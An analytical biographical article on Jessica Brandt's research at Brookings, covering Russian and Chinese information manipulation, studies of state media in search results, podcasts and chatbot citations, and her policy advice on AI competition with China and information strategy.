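# Jessica Brandt at the Brookings Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative

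## Brandt's post at Brookings and her comparison of Russia and China

Jessica Brandt is an American foreign policy researcher who studies information manipulation, meaning a state's use of false, misleading or disguised content to shape opinion at home or abroad. From 2021 to late 2023 she was policy director of the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology (AIET) Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The initiative researches how to govern AI and other new technologies and connects the Brookings centers that work on the subject.

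According to the CV on the Brookings Institution's *Jessica Brandt* page, Brandt came to Brookings in 2013, after a master's degree at Harvard, as special adviser to its president, and was a fellow in its Foreign Policy program from 2015 to 2019. From 2019 to 2021 she headed policy and research at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group at the German Marshall Fund that tracks interference by authoritarian states. She then returned to Brookings as policy director and Foreign Policy fellow, and left to run the Foreign Malign Influence Center, a US intelligence office. When the interviewer for the Council on Foreign Relations' *How I Got My Career in Foreign Policy* called the moves of 2019 and 2021 pivots, Brandt disagreed, saying she had gone back to Brookings to continue the same work. Her publication list supports this, since most of what she wrote at the AI initiative is about propaganda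 and little is about AI.

### An asymmetric competition

That work is based on the idea that democracies are in "a persistent, asymmetric competition with autocracies", as Brandt wrote in *Washington Needs a Plan for Pushing Back on Autocratic Advances* (2021). The competition is persistent because it continues between elections and without a war, and asymmetric because the two sides have different strengths and constraints. Brandt places it in four connected domains: politics, economics, technology and information. Her examples include secret payments to political parties, Chinese exports of surveillance systems, and a troll farm in Ghana that Russian operatives set up to reach Black American voters before the 2020 election. A task force of 30 experts that the Alliance for Securing Democracy convened in mid-2020 had already used a similar phrase, "persistent asymmetric threat", in a report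 Brandt co-wrote.

Openness is the most important asymmetry in her argument, and she thinks its value depends on the time horizon. In the short run it is a weakness. Brandt argued in *How Democracies Can Win an Information Contest Without Undercutting Their Values* (2021) that anyone abroad can easily join a democracy's public debate and deny having done so. A government that tries to keep them out soon comes into conflict with its own citizens' right to speak. Moscow and Beijing have much less of this problem because they control much of what their citizens read and face few political consequences for lying. They can also abuse the big social media platforms without worrying about harming the companies, which are mostly Western.

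*Autocratic Approaches to Information Manipulation* (2022) sets out Brandt's argument that open societies have a long-run advantage because they can correct their mistakes. Journalists expose corruption and citizens tell officials when a policy has failed, so the government can change course. Autocracies find this harder, and accurate information about their own failures threatens them. Brandt concludes that democracies should compete with truthful information rather than copy their rivals' deceptions.

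However, correction works only if citizens believe they can establish the facts, and Brandt holds that Russian and Chinese campaigns wear down that belief. Enough damage in the short run would therefore reduce the long-run advantage. Brandt describes how the advantage would arise but does not measure it, and she concedes that debunking a falsehood works only partly and can even entrench it.

### Methods that Russia and China share

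Brandt compared Russia and China in "How Autocrats Manipulate Online Information", a September 2021 article in *The Washington Quarterly*. Her 2022 paper for AidData, a university research lab at William & Mary, builds on that article and adds material from the first months of the full-scale war in Ukraine.

Brandt finds that the Russian and Chinese governments both get their content into search results. After Russian-backed fighters shot down flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing all 298 people aboard, Russian state media published several false accounts of the crash, which appeared among Google's "Top Stories" for weeks. Brandt and colleagues later found that Chinese state outlets rank high in searches about Xinjiang, the region where Beijing represses the Uyghur minority. She leaves open whether either government does this on purpose. State media need neither profit nor readers,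 so they keep writing about a conspiracy theory after a Western newspaper has debunked it once and moved on. Because search engines favor fresh and relevant pages, the volume of state coverage may be enough to make it rank high.

Russia and China also both spread their messages through Westerners. Russian proxy sites publish fringe writers from the countries they target, who know the local idiom and make the sites look homegrown. In 2021 a public relations agency with ties to Russia offered French and German bloggers money to tell their followers that the Pfizer vaccine had killed hundreds of people. China began doing this later. In 2020 its diplomats mostly relied on other governments' media, and Russia's RT and Venezuela's TeleSur were among the ten outlets not owned by Beijing that they retweeted most. By the 2022 Winter Olympics the Chinese government was paying influencers on TikTok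 and Instagram, in a campaign that reached roughly four million users.

The third method Russia and China share is spreading conspiracy theories. Brandt's best example is the false story that the United States was developing biological weapons in Ukraine. Russia took it from the American far right, and China then repeated it, at times more aggressively than Russia did. Russia used the story to help justify its invasion, while China used it to make another story about American laboratories easier to believe. For two years, Beijing had been suggesting that the coronavirus came from Fort Detrick, a US Army facility in Maryland.

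### Methods particular to each

Brandt assigns perception hacking to Russia. The term means exploiting the public's expectation of interference to make people believe that someone manipulated an election, whether or not anyone did. In *Leaks, Lies, and Altered Tape*, a paper for the Alliance for Securing Democracy (2020), Brandt and her co-author Amber Frankland credit it to Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy. They give two main examples:

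- **The 2018 midterms.** Shortly before polls closed, a website announced that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm notorious from the 2016 election, had run a successful campaign that nobody had noticed. The site carried a list of fake Instagram accounts and a spreadsheet that purported to show the results of every Senate race in advance. People connected with it sent taunting messages to reporters, who mostly ignored them.
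- **The 2020 Iowa caucuses.** The app for reporting the Democratic results malfunctioned and delayed the count. Russian state media and diplomats then amplified false claims that party elites and the "corporate media" had rigged the contest. The claims seem to have started with Americans.

The method appeals to operators because they don't have to change a vote or even reach many people, only persuade them that someone might have changed votes. It also creates a dilemma for officials, because a detailed public warning can spread the suspicion they want to dispel, while silence invites partial and politicized leaks. However, neither example shows that Russia reduced anyone's trust in an election. One is a stunt that the press declined to cover, and the other is an American rumor that Russian outlets repeated. The attribution of the 2018 site is also inconsistent. The 2020 paper describes a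 site that claimed to belong to the troll farm, but in 2022 Brandt writes that the troll farm itself made the announcement, and she cites no newer source for it.

Russia also specializes in what Brandt calls retail influence, which targets individual journalists, activists and politicians. In "Operation Secondary Infektion", which researchers exposed in 2019, one set of fake accounts posted a forged story on a small site, a second set expanded it in several languages, and a third brought it to the traditional media's attention. Few people shared the posts. A similar operation put genuine British-American trade documents on Reddit, then tweeted and emailed them to British politicians and activists until they made the news. Brandt says Russia shifted away from mass trolling because platforms had become better at detecting it and Americans were producing enough divisive content themselves.

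China's distinctive methods rely on volume. Its diplomats regularly engage with accounts that look fake, which creates an appearance of popular agreement. One such account belonged to a Fort Lauderdale food blog and seems to have been repurposed to push pro-China content. Brandt suspects that China's diplomats do this because Beijing blocks Twitter at home and so has no natural base of supporters on the platform. China also swamps criticism of its human rights record. In April 2020 it launched an English-language account, Discover Xinjiang, with glossy pictures of scenery and Uyghur culture, and its diplomats attached hashtags for the Muslim holiday of Eid to posts about the region.

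### A declining power and a rising one

In her testimony to a House subcommittee, *Countering China and Russia's asymmetric activity in Latin America*, Brandt (2023) traces these differences to each state's position. Russia is by many measures a declining power. It gains when its rivals are divided, even if it wins no admirers, and so it has "little to lose and perhaps something to gain from exposure". China is rising and wants other countries to accept it as a responsible leader, so it has much to lose from exposure. Consistent with this, Russian state media almost never cover Russia, while Chinese state media cover China a great deal. Brandt also attributes the differences partly to experience, since Russian intelligence services have practiced subversion abroad for decades and China is newer to it.

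The testimony draws on "Sino-Russian Splits", an October 2022 article in *The Washington Quarterly* that Brandt wrote with Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank. The article extends the comparison to coercion more broadly. In economics, Russia exploits its commodity exports, above all energy. Its state oil company Rosneft put about $9 billion into Venezuela between 2010 and 2019, a project that one executive called purely political. China exploits the size of its market. It has punished neighbors with boycotts, tariffs and import restrictions, but in Latin America it has mostly used loans and infrastructure to build leverage for later. In politics, Russia is willing to send security services and mercenaries far from home, while China has tended to confine subversion to its own region. In cyberspace, Russia breaks into networks near its borders to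 punish critics, steal material for later leaks and disrupt infrastructure. In Asia, the worry about China is more that Beijing could use equipment from Chinese companies to spy on the people who use it.

These regional details complicate the simple contrast in which Russia destroys and China courts. Russia is as much a declining power in Latin America as in Europe, yet Brandt finds little sign there of the attacks on elections and computer networks that it carries out closer to home, because in Latin America it is looking for friends. Decline alone therefore cannot explain what Moscow does. As Brandt acknowledges in the testimony, its actions also depend largely on its local aims and the means available.

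### Objections and later evidence

Brandt's comparison relies on well-chosen examples. In her 2022 paper, she aims to highlight trends of interest to policymakers without attempting full coverage, and she has no rule for which cases to include. This matters most for her claims that only one state uses a method, since a few examples of Russia using it don't show that China doesn't. Much of the evidence also comes from official accounts and state media on Twitter, where China's careful public image is bound to be prominent.

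Her account of motives has a related weakness, because she mostly infers them from the conduct they are supposed to explain. There is some independent support for her account of China's motives, since Xi Jinping told journalists in 2016 to do better at telling China's story, according to a companion paper from AidData. Russia's motive is more open to dispute. A Carnegie Endowment study of Russian thinking on information war ties it to regime security, the Kremlin's old fear that hostile ideas will defeat the state from within. Russia could have that fear even if it were growing stronger.

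Other researchers have disagreed about how much Russia and China differ. In January 2021, CNAS's *Mendacious Mixture* argued that China's use of disruptive Russian tactics during the pandemic cast doubt on the usual contrast between the two. Dubow, Lucas and Morris, who collected 144,000 articles and posts from Russian and Chinese officials and state media for the Center for European Policy Analysis, also found that China had become more conspiratorial. But they found significant differences in strategy and little evidence of explicit cooperation, a conclusion that is close to Brandt's and draws on much broader evidence. The NATO StratCom COE, a research center on strategic communications, likewise concluded that the two had grown more alike mainly because China adopted some Russian methods.

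Russia and China can use similar methods without imitating each other. In *Comrades in Tweets*, Gabuev and Kovachich (2021) argue that the two propaganda systems mostly work separately. They write in The Moscow Times (2021) that one common model was American digital diplomacy under President Obama, which each government studied on its own. Brandt wrote in 2021 that Beijing had adopted many of the Kremlin's tactics. In a later article, as summarized by Democracy Digest, she and Cooper were more careful, writing that the two approaches are increasingly aligned but that in most cases it is unclear whether the governments are learning from each other or coordinating.

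Since then China seems to have moved further in Russia's direction. Ivana Karásková, who leads the China team at the Czech think tank AMO, said in May 2026 that China "has rapidly adopted the methods Russia previously used in our region", according to MapInfluenCE's *Round table at the Chamber of Deputies* (2026). Incident counts cannot yet confirm her judgment. The EU's diplomatic service logged 540 cases of foreign information manipulation in 2025. It traced 29% to Russia and 6% to China but could not attribute the other 65%, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia scales up disinformation operations with AI, new report shows*.

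The American midterms of November 2026 offer a more direct test. On October 29, Cook wrote in *PRC Media Influence and U.S. Midterms* (2026) that public reporting had identified no visible Chinese activity aimed at the vote, whereas Russia's efforts were more aggressive. Cook also warned that researchers had barely looked at the messaging app WeChat or at Chinese AI models. The next day the research firm Graphika published a counterexample, which Tang reported in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026). Spamouflage, a long-running network with likely links to China, was posing as American voters and questioning the integrity of elections and the legitimacy of American democracy. Graphika had seen very similar tactics in 2024.

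Brandt had treated this sort of divisive content as Russia's priority. Going by the published description, it falls short of perception hacking, because the accounts cast doubt on elections without exploiting a fear of foreign interference. It also does not clearly refute her explanation. A government that cares about its image can still stir up division if it expects to get away with it, and the Chinese embassy did deny any interference. On this reading, however, concern for image predicts only that China will hide such work, not that it will refrain from it, which makes the theory hard to test.

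The old contrast holds up better in execution. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who has tracked the network, told Tang that it is "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" and has no chance of tipping a real political debate. He thinks it is better at suppressing information by harassing members of the Chinese diaspora whose views Beijing dislikes.

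## Measuring Chinese and Russian propaganda in search results and podcasts

Chinese state media can reach American readers without posing as Americans, because their articles appear in search results. In *Winning the Web*, Brandt, Schafer and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens for Xinjiang and the origins of COVID-19, two subjects on which Beijing is sensitive. Brookings and the Alliance for Securing Democracy published the report in May 2022.

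### What the team counted

The team chose 12 search terms. Seven concerned Xinjiang:

- the region's name, "Uyghur", and the cities of Kashgar and Urumqi
- "Adrian Zenz", an anthropologist whom Beijing often attacks
- "Xinjiang debunked" and "Xinjiang terrorism"

The other five concerned the pandemic:

- "Fort Detrick"
- "Unit 731", a Japanese biological weapons unit of the Second World War that Chinese officials have linked to Fort Detrick
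- "Huanan seafood market", the site in Wuhan of the earliest believed cases
- "EVALI coronavirus" and "EVALI virologist", after a vaping injury that Chinese state media have tried to tie to American laboratories

Every day from November 1, 2021, to February 28, 2022, the researchers searched for each term on five services, browsing incognito to limit personalized results. They recorded the first page of results, or the top ten on YouTube, and checked each source against the Alliance's list of Chinese state outlets and accounts. Because they classified results by publisher rather than content, a state agency's routine report from Kashgar would count the same as one promoting a conspiracy theory.

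| Service | Results recorded | From Chinese state media | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 14,310 | 3,525 | 25% |
| YouTube | 14,160 | 3,568 | 25% |
| Bing News | 12,477 | 2,260 | 18% |
| Google Search | 13,255 | 1,076 | 8% |
| Bing Search | 15,840 | 762 | 5% |
| All five | 70,042 | 11,191 | 16% |

State media accounted for 5,785 of the 26,787 results from the two news services combined, or about 22%. The share for the two web searches combined was 6%.

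The report's best-known figure, 88%, is the share of days on which at least one state outlet appeared in the top news results for the plain term "Xinjiang" (106 of 120 days). On YouTube, the share was 98% (118 days). A day counts toward the 88% even if only one of the roughly 20 results on the two news pages came from state media. The 22% figure is the share of all news results, across all 12 terms, that came from state media.

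The two measures can differ widely even for a single term. Over the 120 days, news searches for "Xinjiang" returned 340 state media results, 253 on Bing News and 87 on Google News. That is 2.8 a day, or about 15% of the results. Even a small share can put state media in the results on most days. If each of 20 results had an independent one-in-ten chance of coming from state media, at least one would do so on about 88% of days (1 − 0.9²⁰).

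CyberScoop's *Chinese state media propaganda found in 88% of Google, Bing news searches* applied the figure for one search term to news searches in general. State media appeared in news results for "Uyghur" on only 10 days, and ordinary web searches for "Xinjiang" returned no state media.

### Why state media rank well

Brandt's explanation is that state outlets keep publishing on a subject after others have moved on. This depends on search engines favoring new pages. Brandt and colleagues add that state outlets can operate without paywalls. Their results for individual search terms partly test whether newness matters. "Unit 731" produced 596 state media results on Google News and none in web search. Many reliable pages about the unit exist, but few are new, so a service that favors new pages is more likely to return Chinese coverage.

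The vaping terms showed the opposite pattern. State media appeared in results for "EVALI virologist" on 111 days in web search but only 2 in news search. The paper compares this to a data void, a search term for which little reliable material exists, so whoever uses the phrase can dominate the results.

But freshness does not explain some of the most persistent results. On YouTube, state media held first place for "Fort Detrick" on 102 days. One video from the state broadcaster CGTN was at the top 78 times, although CGTN had posted it in July 2021, three months before the study began. A shortage of competing videos seems to explain these results better.

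State media accounted for about 8% of results for the pandemic terms, compared with 22% for the Xinjiang terms. Brandt and her co-authors suggest that reputable outlets had published far more about COVID-19 and that technology companies had worked to protect health information, but they acknowledge that this is speculation after the fact. If the second reason is right, the companies can reduce state media's share of results on subjects they consider important.

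### Republished articles and the proposed remedies

These counts leave out state media articles that other outlets reprint. The team found 65 such articles at 19 outlets in 16 countries by matching headlines exactly. Including them would raise the state media total by nearly 10%. The *Helsinki Times*, an English-language Finnish site, has a section for material from China Daily. The site's reprint of a Xinhua article about diplomats who "debunk lies" appeared in web searches for "Xinjiang debunked" on 119 of 120 days.

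On YouTube, the team also looked for vloggers whom the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had linked to Beijing. Including 16 of these accounts would raise the YouTube count by 27%, from 3,568 to 4,522. This addition is less certain than the reprints, because the institute identified the vloggers partly by how often Chinese officials and state media shared their videos.

The authors ask search companies to label state outlets and to mark reprinted articles or link to the originals. They also want companies to warn users when the results for a contested term are poor, and to explain how they rank state media. Google and Microsoft had just demoted Russian outlets, and the authors ask whether the same criteria apply to other countries. They argue that news organizations should reconsider reprint agreements that lack safeguards for editorial independence.

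Brandt and her co-author Valerie Wirtschafter do not call for a ban on Chinese state media. They wrote in *How China uses search engines to spread propaganda*, an article for Brookings, that removing it entirely would deprive users of a flawed but important way to understand China. Labels are a more modest remedy because they identify an article's publisher without changing its rank. Labels on state media websites would not cover the *Helsinki Times* reprint.

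Microsoft's Bing told CyberScoop that it was reviewing the findings. Google said that it combats coordinated influence operations while protecting access to information, and that outside research shows Google Search returns high-quality results, especially compared with other search engines. On these 12 terms, however, Google Search returned a larger share of state media than Bing Search. Google also did not address the main finding, which concerned Google News and YouTube. According to Brandt and Wirtschafter's article, Microsoft also said it would consider labels for state-sponsored content. The article discloses that both companies fund Brookings.

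### Limits of the search study

The authors concede that they have not shown intent, although their subtitle, "How Beijing exploits search results", suggests it. They argue that the effect on audiences is largely the same either way, but intent matters for the remedy, since a company can penalize manipulation more easily than frequent publishing. They also expect their totals to be too low, because they cannot identify every reprint or paid influencer. They leave the effects of language and location to future research.

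Later research provides evidence of intent on the Russian side. In *Search engine manipulation to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda*, Williams and Carley (2023) found that a network of low-quality websites had artificially boosted pro-Kremlin pseudo-think tanks by generating millions of links to them. Google's algorithm appeared to be penalizing the think tanks' sites.

The choice of terms is a more serious limit than any the authors discuss. They describe four of the 12 as "primed", meaning that Chinese messaging promotes the phrase or the idea behind it. Those four produced 5,508 of the 11,191 state media results, or 49%. The overall 16% is therefore a poor guide to what a typical person sees, and a different list could have produced a much higher or lower number. The results for "Xinjiang", "Kashgar" and "Urumqi" are stronger evidence because someone with no exposure to propaganda might search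 for them. But Chinese outlets cover Chinese cities, and the study has no comparison with uncontroversial ones, so it is hard to know how much state media to expect.

The 70,042 observations also include many of the same pages counted again on different days. This makes sense for measuring what searchers would encounter, but it makes the evidence look broader than it is.

Finally, the study measures what was available, not what people read or believed. The CGTN video about Fort Detrick had fewer than 27,000 views, which suggests that few people made that search.

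### Two shorter studies from 2022

Brandt and Wirtschafter had used a similar method on Russia a few months earlier. In *The surprising performance of Kremlin propaganda on Google News*, which Brookings published on March 1, 2022, they tracked searches during the week of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. For "DPR" and "LPR", the abbreviations of the two Russian-backed breakaway regions, Russian state media was the top result on five of seven days and in the top two every day. On February 22, it also supplied 40% of the top results for "Kiev", the Russian-derived spelling of the capital, though its share then fell.

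Searches for the regions' full names instead returned pages of authoritative coverage that Google seemed to have curated. Because the wording of a search could determine whether a reader saw the Russian state agency TASS or independent reporting, *Winning the Web* later recommended that search engines link related terms. The original article acknowledges that these abbreviations were not the most common searches and that it covered only English-language searches from the United States. On the day the article appeared, Google announced that it had removed Russian state-funded publishers from Google News. Governments and the public were already pressing technology companies to act, so there is no reason to attribute the removal to the article.

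The other study, Brookings' *Popular podcasters spread Russian disinformation about Ukraine biolabs*, concerned the false story about American biological weapons in Ukraine. Brandt, Wirtschafter and Adya Danaditya selected political podcasts that were in Apple's top 100 or that Apple recommended to those shows' listeners. They transcribed episodes from March 8 to 18, 2022, whose descriptions mentioned biological weapons or laboratories, and also checked transcripts of episodes posted on YouTube.

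They found segments on the story in 30 episodes from 13 shows. Twenty-seven of the episodes supported it, and three aired it without taking a position. Steve Bannon and Charlie Kirk each covered it in five episodes, while Ben Shapiro debunked it. In 21 episodes, the speakers also made claims about COVID-19.

It is less clear that the podcasters were spreading *Russian* disinformation. The story had circulated on the American far right for at least a week before March 8, when State Department official Victoria Nuland told the Senate that Ukraine had biological research facilities. Several of the episodes aired soon after. The study also looked for one story at the height of its popularity and did not compare the 30 episodes with the total number of political episodes in those ten days.

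A later study by Brandt and others, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *How Kremlin Narratives About Ukraine Spread or Don't on U.S. Political Podcasts*, corrects for this. They transcribed 1,885 episodes on Ukraine-related topics from the first year of the war. They found endorsement of pro-Kremlin narratives to be "a rare event" and attributed it mainly to domestic culture-war concerns rather than sympathy for Russia. The biological weapons story was one of the four narratives they coded, according to Brookings' *Echoes across the airwaves*. The two results are compatible, since 27 episodes would be 1.4% of the larger sample. But the larger sample makes American podcasts look like a much less reliable channel for Moscow than the first study did.

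### Chatbots that cite state media

Brandt expected language models to make the search problem worse, and chatbots with web access now answer many questions that people used to ask search engines. Because these chatbots cite their sources, researchers can count how often they cite state media too.

For *Talking points*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of the 300 responses, 18% cited a source attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Brandt's team found a similar effect of wording with "Xinjiang debunked".

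The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, reported a much higher figure in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026). Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan in late 2025, and found "state-aligned" media in 57% of responses. This category is broad, and the figure seems to largely reflect Qatari media, since the chatbots directed users to Al Jazeera 52% of the time. China Daily appeared for 20% of the Taiwan questions. Every prompt told the chatbot to cite its sources. When the researchers repeated the test through the interface for software developers, citations of the pro-Russian Pravda network fell by about 80%, a drop they could not explain.

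Both of these percentages count a response if it has at least one such citation, so they are more like the 88% of days than the 22% of results. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher and Carley (2026) instead measured shares of citations across seven AI systems. With English prompts, they found no preference for state-controlled media relative to its web traffic. But when prompts were in a country's own language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference. Russian prompts produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as English prompts, and Mandarin prompts produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media.

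State outlets in the native-language sample received about the share of citations that their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets of similar size received only 61% of theirs. The apparent preference for state media is therefore partly due to commercial outlets being cited less than expected. The study cautions that statistical claims from this sample are hard to defend. Maristany de las Casas found that language made little difference, but he tested only Western European languages, so the two studies do not conflict.

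Citing a state outlet is also different from repeating its falsehoods. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard, which rates news sites, to test 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026 they put 30 English questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than search results did, even though a search engine passed if just one relevant first-page result did not repeat the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rates as search links.

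Google disputed the method and said the questions were rare. Microsoft said its answers were based on search results. The failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary.

Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools on ten false pro-China claims. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap mainly to the sources available in each language.

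The supply of sources is changing in English too. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined FineWeb, a large collection of web pages for training language models. Among its English pages from state and public media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump came mostly because independent public broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages. This extends Brandt's point about paywalls, since when some outlets restrict access to their work, those that give it away make up more of what is available.

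The 93% is less alarming than it sounds. All state and public media together made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025. The controlled category also includes Voice of America and its sister broadcasters, which the database behind the study reclassified in 2025. Across all years, the United States supplied more "controlled" English pages than Russia did.

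## Her advice on competing with China over AI and with autocracies over information

Brandt asked much more of the US government than of search companies. In 2022 she and four Brookings colleagues proposed a plan for competing with China over AI, and in 2023 she gave the Senate a strategy for competing with autocracies over information.

### The 2022 brief on AI

Brandt, Kreps and colleagues (2022), in *Succeeding in the AI Competition with China*, warned that China threatened to outpace the United States and its allies in AI research and in setting technical standards. They grouped their proposals under talent; norms and standards; research and development; and trade, investment and industrial policy. All five signed the brief jointly, so Brandt's own proposals cannot be identified.

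They complain that the government's data on talent are too coarse to show which technical fields the country is strong or weak in. They want federal agencies to collect better figures and compare them with forecasts of what industry will need. They also want more vocational training, since turning research into products takes welders and electricians as well as programmers. They take no side on H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners, but ask for a study of whether there are enough and whether the visa should tie a worker to one employer.

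The part on norms concerns the international bodies that write technical specifications for new products. Beijing directs China's work in these bodies, while Washington has mostly left participation to American companies. The authors want the State Department's new cyber bureau to have enough staff to take part. They also want academics and companies to draw up voluntary standards for certifying AI firms that support democratic values, starting with firms whose products could be used for surveillance.

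They recommended research on homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with data while it stays encrypted. They also expected bandwidth and energy to limit conventional chips, so they wanted public money for chips modeled on the brain, chips that compute with light, and machine learning on quantum computers.

The authors are most skeptical of existing policy in the trade section. They accept sanctions and export controls "tailored to advanced military technologies" but think Washington's approach had been mostly defensive, which they say risks lost sales and growth for American companies and higher prices for consumers. They also warn against moving too much production home. They argue that spreading chipmaking across more countries is reasonable because Taiwan made 92% of the most advanced chips, but that the same logic shouldn't be applied to the whole technology industry. Removing every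 Chinese firm from the Pentagon's supply chains would probably be infeasible. They suggest a three-month reserve of chips as a cheaper hedge.

Two of the proposals call for working with China. The authors want more frequent expert talks with Chinese counterparts about high-risk uses of AI, and international research on technical AI safety that includes Chinese institutions, with exchanges between Chinese researchers and US-funded laboratories. They note that safety research had little funding and often depended on private philanthropy. They argue that including China serves US interests, because both countries were near the frontier and misuse of a Chinese system could hurt Americans too. They do not discuss how to keep such exchanges from helping China build more capable systems, the obvious concern in a brief about staying ahead.

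### The brief and later events

In October 2022, a month after the brief appeared, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and it extended the controls in 2023. These rules are hard to place in the brief's scheme because the same chips have both military and commercial uses.

Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large amounts of computing power harder to get, but had also pushed Beijing to build its own chip industry faster. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41%. Brandt and her co-authors had warned of costs like these lost sales, but they were worried about retaliation and missed growth, not about speeding up a rival industry. They had also said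 little about what controls might achieve.

Chinese models are now close behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of benchmark results. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

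The 93-day gap depends partly on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Still, other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla also estimated about four months for Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

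China has not overtaken the United States in public models, but it has stayed within a few months despite having much less computing power. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without export controls, so this does not show whether the brief was right about them. Chan says Chinese laboratories also train their models on the outputs of American ones, although he thinks this explains only part of their progress.

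The research proposals have aged less well. The brief came out shortly before ChatGPT and does not mention language models or open-weight releases. Its proposals focused on new kinds of hardware as the source of the next advance, but American companies have deployed conventional AI chips by the hundreds of thousands. By Chan's count, four of them planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. He also reports that downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have passed those of American ones. These downloads influence which technology the world adopts, but outside the standards bodies that the brief treated as a concern.

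Some of the proposals became policy, though there is no sign that the brief was the reason. The brief had suggested tracking American investment in Chinese start-ups important to national security. In August 2023 President Biden went further and ordered a program that would ban some investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and require companies to report others. American and Chinese officials also discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. But in April 2026 Chan was still suggesting that the two countries consider common safety protocols, and he described policy on AI risks as largely underdeveloped and left to the private sector. He added that US government tests had found Chinese models weaker in basic safety features, which strengthens the brief's case for talks.

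### A strategy for information

On May 3, 2023, Brandt testified to a Senate subcommittee on whether the United States was winning the "global information wars". In her written statement, published by Brookings (2023), she described the competition between democracies and autocracies as asymmetric and proposed that Washington use its own advantages instead of only responding to its rivals.

The central proposal comes from American cyber policy, where "persistent engagement" means operating against opponents continuously instead of waiting for an attack. Brandt wanted the same approach to information, with sustained campaigns, "grounded in truthful messaging", about corruption and repression under autocratic governments. She meant the campaigns for people living under those governments and people in countries where democracy is weak or slipping.

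She advised against rebutting falsehoods one at a time. When Moscow answers criticism by pointing to American faults, a rebuttal "only prolongs the conversation on the competitor's terms", and it can draw attention to a claim few people had noticed. She recommended that Washington instead support independent journalism abroad and promote freedom of information. She thought this would put autocrats on the defensive, because their power depends on controlling what people know.

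Brandt also looked outside the information domain for tools. Her main example was the American cyber operation that reportedly took Russia's troll farm offline for a few days around the 2018 midterms, and she also mentioned later operations around the 2020 and 2022 elections. In her view, Washington could also use the central place of the US economy to punish those who run destructive campaigns, in practice through sanctions. It should also share information and coordinate its responses with allies.

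The statement offers no evidence that truthful campaigns change minds or weaken autocrats, and a few days offline is a modest result for a cyber operation. The best support came from another witness, Amanda Bennett, who then headed the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), the federal body that oversees Voice of America (VOA) and other broadcasters to foreign audiences. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Global Information Wars* (2023), she likewise says that much of her networks' power comes from providing an alternative instead of pushing back. Radio Free Asia's audience had surged during China's 2022 protests, as had Iranian audiences after Mahsa Amini died in custody. But those people were looking for news about their own countries, which is a better argument for journalism than for campaigns.

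### Why Latin America came first

Brandt made five recommendations for USAGM, and the first was to move attention and money to Latin America. She had already written a paper on Russian propaganda in the region with Wirtschafter in December 2022, which she cited to the Senate. Her new evidence came mostly from social media:

- Three of the five most retweeted Russian state media accounts in early 2023 posted in Spanish.
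- RT en Español, the Spanish service of Russia's RT, had 29.6 million likes on TikTok, more than Telemundo, Univision, BBC Mundo or El País.
- On Facebook, RT en Español had more followers than any other international broadcaster in Spanish. China's CGTN en Español had about six times as many as VOA's Spanish service.

She attributed this at least partly to how Washington allocated its funding. VOA's Latin America division had a 2023 budget of just over $10 million, less than half the Eurasia division's and less than a quarter of the East Asia and Pacific division's. None of VOA's 12 overseas bureaus was in Latin America.

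Bennett gave a very different picture at the same hearing. She said VOA's Spanish service reached more than 66 million adults in Latin America every week, at a yearly cost of 8 cents each. It reached 47% of adults in Bolivia and 39% in Ecuador, while RT reached 5% or less in each market and CGTN 6% or less.

Both sets of numbers can be right because they measure different things. VOA places many programs on popular local stations, and USAGM's surveys include people who watch them without knowing that VOA made them. In a written answer to Senator Bill Hagerty, the subcommittee's senior Republican, Bennett conceded that the lead shrinks when surveys count only people who knowingly use the brand. In many countries, the rivals' reach is then similar or larger. Followers and likes measure an account's popularity on one platform, and a Spanish-language account can collect them from anywhere.

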